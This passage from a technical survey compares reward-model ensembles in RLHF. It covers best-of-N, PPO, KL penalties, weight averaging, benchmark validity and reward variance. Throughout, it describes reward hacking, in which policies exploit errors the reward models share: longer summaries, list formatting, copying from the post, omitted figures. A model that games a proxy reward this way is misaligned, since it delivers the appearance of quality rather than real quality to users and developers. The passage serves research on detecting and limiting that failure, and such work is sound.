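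With flipped labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. This suggests why the penalty helped, since the policy trained on the mean was probably finding responses that some members overrated. The higher gold scores are stronger evidence that the penalty worked than the lower variance is, because variance doesn't reveal errors that the members share.

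Ensemble size made less difference beyond four members. Results improved noticeably from three members to four, but a fifth usually changed little.

Coste and colleagues describe the cautious rules' answers as strong, but the published samples show that a higher gold score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained by PPO on one reward model wrote a long answer that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short distance to the south.

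### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

The members of each of those ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) tested whether members with different pretraining seeds make a better ensemble. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful conversational replies, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. For the first two, the reward models learned from human preferences rather than from a gold model's labels.

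The researchers first measured how much reward models with the same pretraining seed share each other's overestimates. When a 3B reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choices an average of 2.21 points higher than a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. The gain was probably larger with the same seed because those models make more of the same mistakes as the model that chose the summaries.

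They then compared five-member ensembles of each kind, using the mean of the members' scores to select a response from 64 summaries or 32 replies. The table below shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to the scores of a larger reward model, T5-XXL.

| Task and member size | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
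| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds gain 1.4 to 2.6 points over a single reward model, and those with different pretraining seeds gain 2.5 to 5.8. Eisenstein and colleagues checked the 3B results using PaLM-2, a general language model, as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single reward models by a statistically significant margin. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were significantly better than those with different fine-tuning seeds on summaries, but not on replies.

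In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, whereas Coste and colleagues found it the weakest. Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 candidates, used many smaller members and flipped a quarter of the labels. These choices could explain the difference, since they all make it more likely that one member badly overrates a response. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests on summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest members.

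#### Failures that every member shared

Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point than best-of-N does, and it exposed mistakes that all members of an ensemble shared. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such mistakes in policies trained against ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

| Task | Change in the policy's responses | Size of the change |
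|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies | More answers formatted as lists | From about 8% of answers in the preference data to about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Longer summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | More copying from the post | Longest copied passage doubled |
| News summaries | Shorter summaries | Rapid fall in length |
| News summaries | Fewer specific figures | Rapid fall in the share of summaries containing numbers |

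Some of these habits exaggerate a real pattern in the training data. The Reddit summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but the trained policy's summaries were far longer than both. But lists were equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so raters' choices don't obviously explain why the policy uses them.

The ensemble could not prevent these changes because all its members scored them as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The members' scores then differ little, even though the responses are unlike anything in the preference data. On news summaries, ensembles of either kind improved little on single reward models, probably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing short summaries with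 no figures, which contain few claims that could be false.

### A stronger KL penalty or a larger reward model

A developer worried about overoptimisation can raise the KL penalty without adding any reward models. The table below shows T5-XXL's average scores for helpful replies after reinforcement learning with different penalties. The ensembles average five members with different pretraining seeds.

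| KL penalty $\lambda$ | One 220M model | Five 220M models | One 3B model | Five 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Not tested | Not tested | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

At the weakest penalty tested for the 220M models, using five reward models instead of one raises the score by 1.57 points. Keeping one reward model and raising the penalty to 0.1 adds 1.78 points. With the best penalty for each, the ensemble still leads by 0.32 points, so a comparison at the weakest penalty alone would overstate its benefit about fivefold.

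For the 3B models, the ensemble leads by 0.33 points when each uses its best penalty, and the ensemble's best penalty is the weakest one tested. When $\lambda$ is 0.3, the policy stays so close to its starting point that the ensemble has almost no advantage. An ensemble helps by letting the policy move further before the policy's quality starts to fall.

Coste and colleagues found the same pattern. With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty needed a KL penalty of only 0.01, with no notable loss in gold score. Without a KL penalty, neither ensemble method fully prevented overoptimisation under PPO.

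Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a KL penalty can only limit how far the policy moves, while a better reward estimate can improve true quality at a given distance.

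The other obvious alternative is a larger reward model. The table below compares T5-XXL's average score after reinforcement learning for one reward model, an ensemble of five models of the same size, and one model of the next size up. Each figure uses the best penalty tested for that model or ensemble, and the ensembles use the mean.

| Task and member size | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds | One larger model |
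|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies, 220M | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.83 (770M) |
| Helpful replies, 770M | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 (3B) |
| Reddit summaries, 220M | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 | 1.51 (770M) |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 1.73 (3B) |

The larger model beats ensembles of five fine-tuning seeds in every row, although the ensembles have about 30% to 40% more parameters in total. Ensembles of five pretraining seeds do better, and with 770M members they clearly beat the 3B model on summaries and come close to it on replies. Using the median instead of the mean puts them slightly ahead on replies too, at 2.38. But such an ensemble requires five pretraining runs, and most developers can't make one from openly released models.

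Ensembling doesn't make up for reward models that are too weak for the task. On Reddit summaries, an ensemble of five 220M models scores almost the same as a single 220M model and almost 2 points below a single 770M model.

With best-of-N, an ensemble of five 770M reward models with different pretraining seeds performs about as well as one 3B model. The ensemble wins 85.0% of the time on summaries, compared with 85.3% for the 3B model, and 79.2% on replies, compared with 77.9%. These are the closest published comparisons in this report between an ensemble and a larger model under optimisation, but they cover one family of models from 2023 and rely on an automatic evaluator.

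### Weight averaging and shared backbones

Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaging in 2024 as a way to get the benefits of an ensemble while running only one model. It can work because a small change in a network's parameters has a roughly linear effect on its score. If member $i$ has parameters $\phi_i$ close to the average $\phi_{\text{avg}}$, then

$$r_{\phi_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\phi_{\text{avg}}}(x,y) + (\phi_i - \phi_{\text{avg}})^\top \nabla_\phi r_{\phi_{\text{avg}}}(x,y)$$

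The members' deviations from $\phi_{\text{avg}}$ add up to zero, so averaging the scores removes the second term and leaves approximately the score of the averaged model. This approximation is plausible because the members start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their fine-tuned parameters close together. Ramé and colleagues compared score averaging with weight averaging on 92,000 pairs of summaries unlike those in the training data, and weight averaging was only slightly more accurate.

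They argue that weight averaging also reduces the effect of wrong labels, because it keeps what the training runs have in common and weakens what only one run has memorised. As a simplified example, suppose a network's response to some feature is the product of two weights, one that detects the feature and one that uses it. Member 1 has memorised a mislabelled example, so both its weights for that feature are 1, while both of member 2's are 0. Averaging their predictions gives a response of $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$, whereas averaging their weights first gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

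If both members have weights of 1 for a feature, either method keeps the feature's full effect. This preserves useful features that every run learns, but also a shared bias towards long answers. Weight averaging therefore doesn't solve the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

The paper's best-known result is a 79.4% win rate on Reddit summaries for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a weight-averaged reward model, against one trained on a single reward model. This result does not compare weight averaging with prediction averaging. In the paper's main training curves, averaging more models raised the policy's peak quality and delayed its decline, but the only prediction ensemble shown had two members, while the weight averages had up to ten.

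PaLM-L, a general language model prompted to choose the better summary, judged the comparisons behind the 79.4% win rate. Ramé and colleagues had used the same procedure to label the reward models' training data. The experiment therefore resembles the gold-model design, because the win rate measures how well each policy satisfies the source of its training labels. The researchers report that the procedure performs similarly to human labellers, but that doesn't show that it remains accurate for policies optimised to satisfy it. The win rate also depends on when training stops, because the gap widens once the rival policy starts to decline.

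Ensembles that share a backbone also use less compute. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on more efficient ensembles, which use adapters or weight averaging, has covered only members with the same pretraining. Their own results for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds are therefore the closest guide to how much such ensembles can help. The gains under optimisation may be even smaller for heads on one frozen backbone.

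### Best-of-32 with answers that can be checked

One of the 2026 audits by Afrin and Shihab needs no gold model because it uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where a response is correct if its final answer matches the known one. The researchers tested all 31 possible ensembles of five reward models, from single models to the full five. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem, and each ensemble chose one. The researchers used 200 problems to fit and check their methods and kept 120 for the final test.

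Selecting solutions by the full ensemble's mean score produced a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single reward model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also reduced score inflation, the amount by which a selected response's score exceeds its true quality, by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Averaging over every ensemble of a given size prevents one unusually good or bad member from determining the result of the comparison.

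The published averages translate into these counts on the 120 test problems:

| How the solution was chosen | Correct solutions chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, selected on other problems | 9 |
| CARE-SVD | 11 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error covariance | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean, and the cautious rules beat it by only one problem. The mean beat the best single reward model by three problems, which was not statistically significant either. A developer who can identify the best member in advance may therefore gain less from an ensemble than the comparison with the average member suggests. The mean found 12 of the 44 available correct solutions, and none of the rules achieved most of the possible improvement.

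The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a single attempt. Correct solutions are so rare that a few problems can change the ranking of the methods, and a stronger language model would make different mistakes for the reward models to detect. The result also comes from one task and one source of candidates.

In a separate audit of best-of-32, Afrin and Shihab estimated how many independent reward models an ensemble was equivalent to. They used five reward models from three families, two small language models to write the candidates, and 200 test prompts. A four-member ensemble was equivalent to 1.56 independent members with one language model and 1.49 with the other. This implies an average error correlation of about 0.52 to 0.56, close to the rough estimate from the BaseReward results.

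The four-member ensemble overstated the selected response's quality by 33% less than one of its members alone with the first language model, and by 46% less with the second. Regret, the difference in quality between the best candidate and the selected response, fell by only 10% and 16%. Reducing overstatement helps a developer who relies on the scores themselves, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to show. It doesn't necessarily lead to much better choices, because those depend on how the candidates rank.

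This second audit has no verified answers, so it measures error against a held-out reward model. That model's own mistakes can make the members look more correlated than they are, so the ensemble may be equivalent to somewhat more than 1.5 independent members. Each comparison also uses only one four-member ensemble, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the choice of members.

Neither audit trained a policy. Afrin and Shihab did run a small pilot that used disagreement within an ensemble to choose training data for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The pilot had only three training seeds, too few to establish a benefit or rule one out. It also did not use the ensemble as a reward for training.

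### When the gold model shares the members' errors

The gold-model design treats the gold score as true quality, so it can't detect the gold model's own errors. Suppose that the gold model's score is $g = q + h$, where $q$ is true quality and $h$ is a bias, such as a preference for lists. Reward models trained on its labels tend to learn that bias too, so member $j$'s score is roughly

$$r_j = q + h + e_j$$

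Measured against the gold model, the member's error is $r_j - g = e_j$, which excludes the bias it shares with the gold model. If the policy learns to write more lists, the gold score rises and this counts as an improvement. An ensemble can then appear to have eliminated overoptimisation when it has only removed the errors that the gold model doesn't share. Gao and colleagues warned that correlation between reward models might prevent their results from carrying over to real use.

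Flipping labels at random doesn't create the same problem. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, which gave the members no consistent wrong preference to learn. Human errors are often systematic, as when raters favour a confident answer without checking it, and these errors bias every member in the same direction. An ensemble that performs well with random flips may therefore do much worse with real preference data.

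Eisenstein and colleagues' results depended on which of two models evaluated the policy after reinforcement learning. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, while the PaLM-2 judge was not. PaLM-2 found more cases in which quality declined as the policy moved further from its starting point. T5-XXL was also not much more accurate than the reward models. On helpful replies, it agreed with 71.5% of the human preference labels, compared with an average of 69.2% for the 3B reward models.

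The gold model can also make an ensemble look worse than it is. If the gold model makes mistakes that the members don't share, a good choice by the ensemble can look like an error. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When references disagree this much, an ensemble's measured regret depends on which one the researcher uses.

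An evaluator with different training data and a different base model is less likely to share the ensemble's errors, but the audits of language models show that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Checking against exact answers avoids the problem in mathematics, but it can't show which of two replies is more helpful. For open-ended tasks, people can rate a sample of responses from before and after optimisation. If the gold score rises while the human ratings stay flat or fall, the policy is exploiting an error that the gold model shares with the ensemble.

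## Studies of whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Training a policy against a reward model takes far more compute than running a benchmark, so developers often choose reward models by their benchmark scores. This makes sense only if a higher score correlates with better answers from the system that uses the reward model. Researchers have tested this mostly with single reward models, so applying their results to ensembles requires some extrapolation.

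### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results in best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that Ai2 had fine-tuned on example answers, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models chose one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average score of its chosen responses on the seven tests was 0.87.

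The Factuality domain best predicted the overall result, and Math predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, although together they make up a third of the official mean. They may still matter for uses that the seven tests don't cover.

The result also depends on using a fairly weak language model. With stronger models, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice among them mattered little.

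A correlation of 0.87 is high, but it says little about small differences in score. Suppose that benchmark scores and best-of-16 results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, and that one reward model's benchmark score is $d$ standard deviations above another's. The probability that it also does better in best-of-16 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a reward model that leads another by 10 points has an 89% probability of also doing better in use. The probability is 73% for a lead of 5 points and 60% for a lead of 2 points. Many of the published gains from ensembles are only 2 or 3 points.

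The calculation also assumes that a benchmark lead predicts the same improvement in use for an ensemble as for a single model. The 113 reward models differ in base model, training data and settings, whereas averaging changes only the errors in the scores. Reducing the errors that an ensemble's members don't share should improve best-of-N results too, but a correlation across different models can't show by how much.

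### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by lineage, meaning the family of fine-tuned models each started from. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
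|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

In the first group, a benchmark lead of almost 19 points made no visible difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

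The correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the published figures, depends heavily on which reward models it includes.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on reversed preferences | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine in the first group | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The positive correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results comes from the three deliberately bad reward models. Without them, the correlation is negative because the Llama-based models have high scores but poor PPO results. Within the first group, the correlation of −0.26 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

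Random variation may hide some real differences within that group. Two of the nine reward models have the same listed base model, data and settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap nearly as wide as the group's range.

The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. If a policy improved and then deteriorated, its score reflects its peak performance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about resistance to overoptimisation, a main reason for using an ensemble.

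#### What this implies for mixed ensembles

Mixing reward models from different families is a good way to reduce shared error, but the PPO results suggest that it could make training less effective. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are fairly closely related because both start from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen and Gemma models are more distantly related to them. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that used a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) from the policy, because such models are harder to use in PPO.

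An ensemble whose members mostly come from outside the policy's model family might therefore score well on a benchmark and still train the policy poorly. The experiment included no ensembles, so this is an inference. One member from the policy's own lineage might be enough to prevent the problem, or the other members might outweigh it. The concern applies much less to best-of-N, where the Llama-based reward models did best.

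Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training method of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model. For an ensemble, this could mean training several members from the policy's lineage with different seeds. Such members would suit the policy but probably share more errors.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares benchmark results with human votes on policies trained with the reward models. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of responses that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that programs can check for correctness. The measures include accuracy on pairs, best-of-32 results, and how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 language models matches the ranking from human votes.

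The researchers chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each model scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with another response as the rejected one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train one policy on each reward model's pairs. In September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified models.

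The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On the usual scale for such ratings, this lead means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. The policy trained with InternLM2's 7B reward model scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20B version scored 1173.

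Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models barely predicted them. The correlation for preference accuracy rose to 0.80 when the researchers summarised each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak, and that an average can hide such a domain.

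Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between nine 2024 reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the human votes. They had selected the models for their high RewardBench scores, so the scores covered a narrow range, which makes any correlation unstable.

The benchmark's own correlation of 0.77 is uncertain for similar reasons. It is based on nine models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, and it is among the highest of dozens that the researchers calculated. DPO also used the reward models only to label existing responses, so training could not involve a search for responses that a reward model overrated.

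An ensemble of judges had the highest accuracy on the human preference pairs, at 68.6%, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o alone. The ensemble was not among the nine models used to train policies, so there is no result for a policy trained with it.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the link between accuracy and policy quality without human raters. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gold-score gain from optimising against the substitute with the gain from optimising against the gold model itself.

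On RewardBench prompts and responses, the rank correlation between a substitute reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy optimized with it was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

The researchers then looked for test data and measures that would predict better:

- Taking the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently help. It lowered the correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65.
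- Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.
- The most useful response pairs differed between methods. For best-of-N, they were middling responses against poor ones, and for PPO, good responses against middling ones.
- Calibration error predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

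The calibration result matters for ensembles because ensembling may improve calibration. Better calibration may help a developer decide which answers to check, but it is weak evidence that an ensemble will produce a better policy.

#### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict when true quality and errors are independent and normally distributed. A fixed share $s$ of any gain in score is then real. They calculated the relationship between $s$ and accuracy $a$ numerically, but it also has a simple formula, which follows from the standard result for the signs of two correlated normal variables:

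$$s = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

In this model, the real share of the gain in score is 50% at 75% accuracy, 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. If the model held, an ensemble that raised accuracy from 75% to 80% would make optimisation considerably more productive.

The experiments did not follow this curve closely. Gold scores hardly fell as selection became stronger with one gold model, but with another they fell for nearly all the substitutes, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall, so some of the errors must have had a different structure.

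A reward model's accuracy measures how often it makes mistakes but not what causes them. Two reward models can both be 80% accurate, but one with scattered mistakes is safer to train against than one that consistently overrates a style the policy can easily learn.

### Good overall agreement and poor choices

Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. This can be misleading when the judge's task is to choose among responses to one prompt.

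Suppose an easy prompt has two responses of true quality 8 and 9, and a hard prompt has two of quality 2 and 3. A judge scores the easy prompt's responses 9 and 8, and the hard prompt's 3 and 2. Across all four responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, yet it ranks the worse response higher on both prompts. The correlation is high only because the judge scores both responses to the easy prompt well above both responses to the hard one.

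*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an LLM judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Using the judge to pick a response gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

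If scores and quality were normally distributed within each prompt, the share achieved would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%. The judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of pairwise comparisons, which may explain part of the shortfall. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised the share from 21.1% to 61.2%.

Averaging repeated calls should break many of these ties. But an ensemble could also improve its overall correlation by estimating more accurately how well each prompt is answered on average, which would not help it choose between responses to that prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt.

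### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a reward model's scores differ across a policy's own responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows why this matters for reinforcement learning. It defines reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses to one prompt.

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below. The policy therefore hardly changes when its usual responses all get nearly the same reward.

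Consider a policy that gives answers A, B and C with equal probability and almost never gives answer D.

| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy over all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Reward model 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 100% |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 83% |

Both models' scores span the full range from 0 to 1. In Model 1, almost all of that range separates D from the rest, which doesn't help because the policy doesn't produce D. Model 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order but scores A clearly above the rest.

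Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, which depends on an adjustable number $z_i$ through $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. One training step of size $\eta$ changes that number by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The policy's average true quality starts at 0.70. With $\eta = 1$, one step with model 1 raises it by 0.0007 and one step with model 2 raises it by 0.024, about 37 times as much.

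The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound scales as the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. The bound applies to improvement in both true quality and the reward model's own score.

#### Tests with real language models

The researchers tested this by training a 2.8B-parameter policy with several reward models, after putting the models' scores on a common scale. They used a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by keeping ArmoRM's ranking of responses but shrinking the gaps between their scores.

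| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained with the smaller reward gaps improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models. Early in training, even the gold model produced slower improvement than one of its imperfect substitutes. After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

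The negative correlation for accuracy arises partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate reward model that they designed to make policies improve slowly. Accuracy also became more important later in training. Policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and their gold scores could fall.

High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most but was too inaccurate to raise the gold score as much. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking can be right for every policy.

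Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance but did not change the pattern in the researchers' preliminary experiments. They suggest that when true differences are small, estimates from a limited number of responses are mostly noise, which the multiplication also enlarges.

### What averaging does to the spread of scores

Averaging usually brings scores closer together, which may make a policy learn more slowly from an ensemble, depending on what reduces the spread. The following derivation uses a simple model of the scores and is not a published result.

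If a policy's responses to a prompt are equally likely, the formula for one training step implies that true quality $q$ initially rises at a rate proportional to the covariance between the rewards $r$ and $q$, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)$. Errors unrelated to quality increase the variance of the rewards but not this covariance.

Now let member $j$ give a response the standardised score $r_j = a_j q + e_j$, where $a_j$ measures how strongly the member responds to quality on this prompt and $e_j$ is an error unrelated to quality. For the mean of $J$ members,

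$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar r,q) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathrm{Cov}(r_j,q) = \bar a\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \bar a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q) + \sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

The first term in the variance is signal and the second is error. The table uses $\mathrm{Var}(q)=0.4$, an error variance of $\sigma^2=0.6$ for each member, and a correlation of $\rho=0.6$ between members' errors. In the last row, two members have $a_j=1$ and two have $a_j=0$, perhaps because they can't judge that subject.

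| | Signal variance | Error variance | Total variance | Covariance with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member that responds to quality | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Mean of four such members | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mean of two such members and two that don't respond | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

In the second row, averaging removes only noise. This lowers the total variance, but true quality initially rises as fast as with one member. If the developer rescales the average to a variance of 1, true quality rises about 10% faster.

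In the last row, averaging also removes signal. The initial improvement is half as fast as with one good member, and rescaling doesn't recover all of the loss. Averaging would remove all of the signal if half the members preferred better responses and the other half preferred worse ones just as strongly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* suggests that combining reward models can reduce the risk of very slow training. The derivation supports this, because one member that can't separate the responses slows training without stopping it. But the ensemble's covariance is the average of its members' covariances, so without rescaling, a policy trained on the ensemble improves more slowly at first than one trained on the member with the highest covariance.

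A fall in reward variance alone is therefore not a reason to reject an ensemble. The developer needs labels or gold scores for some of the policy's responses to check whether the reward's covariance with quality has fallen too.

### Scores that change under rewording

A reward model may score the better response higher on a benchmark item but fail to do so when the same text is worded differently. reWordBench (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by altering items from the first RewardBench, for example with typos or paraphrases. Malik and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models can be surprisingly brittle. A score averaged over one version of each item can't reveal this weakness.

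Averaging should make an ensemble's scores steadier only to the extent that rewording affects its members differently. Zhao and colleagues' test with fake citations is related, but it compares ways of combining judges rather than comparing ensembles with single models. A direct test would score the original and reworded items with both an ensemble and a single model, then count how often each changes its choice.

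When Wen and colleagues paraphrased more of the prompts in their test set, accuracy on the set became a weaker predictor of results from PPO training but predicted best-of-N results about as well as before.

### Is accuracy necessary?

Malik and colleagues defend accuracy benchmarks by arguing that a good score is necessary, though not sufficient, for successful training. Their results support a practical version of this claim. The worst of the three reward models trained on reversed preferences lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Accuracy also matters more when optimisation runs longer, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N.

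A reward model doesn't always need higher accuracy to train a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly if it scores one very good response much higher than all others. That case is extreme, but in ordinary training too, a reward model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 produced a slightly better policy than one that scored 68.5.

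The evidence supports using benchmark scores to reject bad reward models more than using them to rank the rest. In the PPO experiment, the minimum acceptable score seems to lie between 41.4 and 49.8, although the models below it also had reversed training labels. If an ensemble scores 79 and a single model scores 76, the benchmark gives little reason to expect that the ensemble will train a better policy.

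### Measurements that would make a comparison informative

A few additional measurements would show whether an ensemble's higher benchmark score is useful in practice.

| Measurement | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses | Tests the choices that the reward model will have to make |
| Covariance between scores and quality within each prompt | Separates lost signal from lost noise |
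| Lowest domain score, as well as the average | Finds weak areas that a policy could exploit |
| Share of choices that change after rewording | Tests whether averaging makes choices steadier |
| True quality at several values of $N$ and several stages of training | Shows when overoptimisation begins |

The first measurement needs a fairly large sample. Suppose an ensemble is 2 percentage points more accurate than a single model, and exactly one of the two is right on 15% of pairs. With about 1,500 pairs, that difference would be barely statistically significant. With about 3,000, a significance test would detect it four times out of five.

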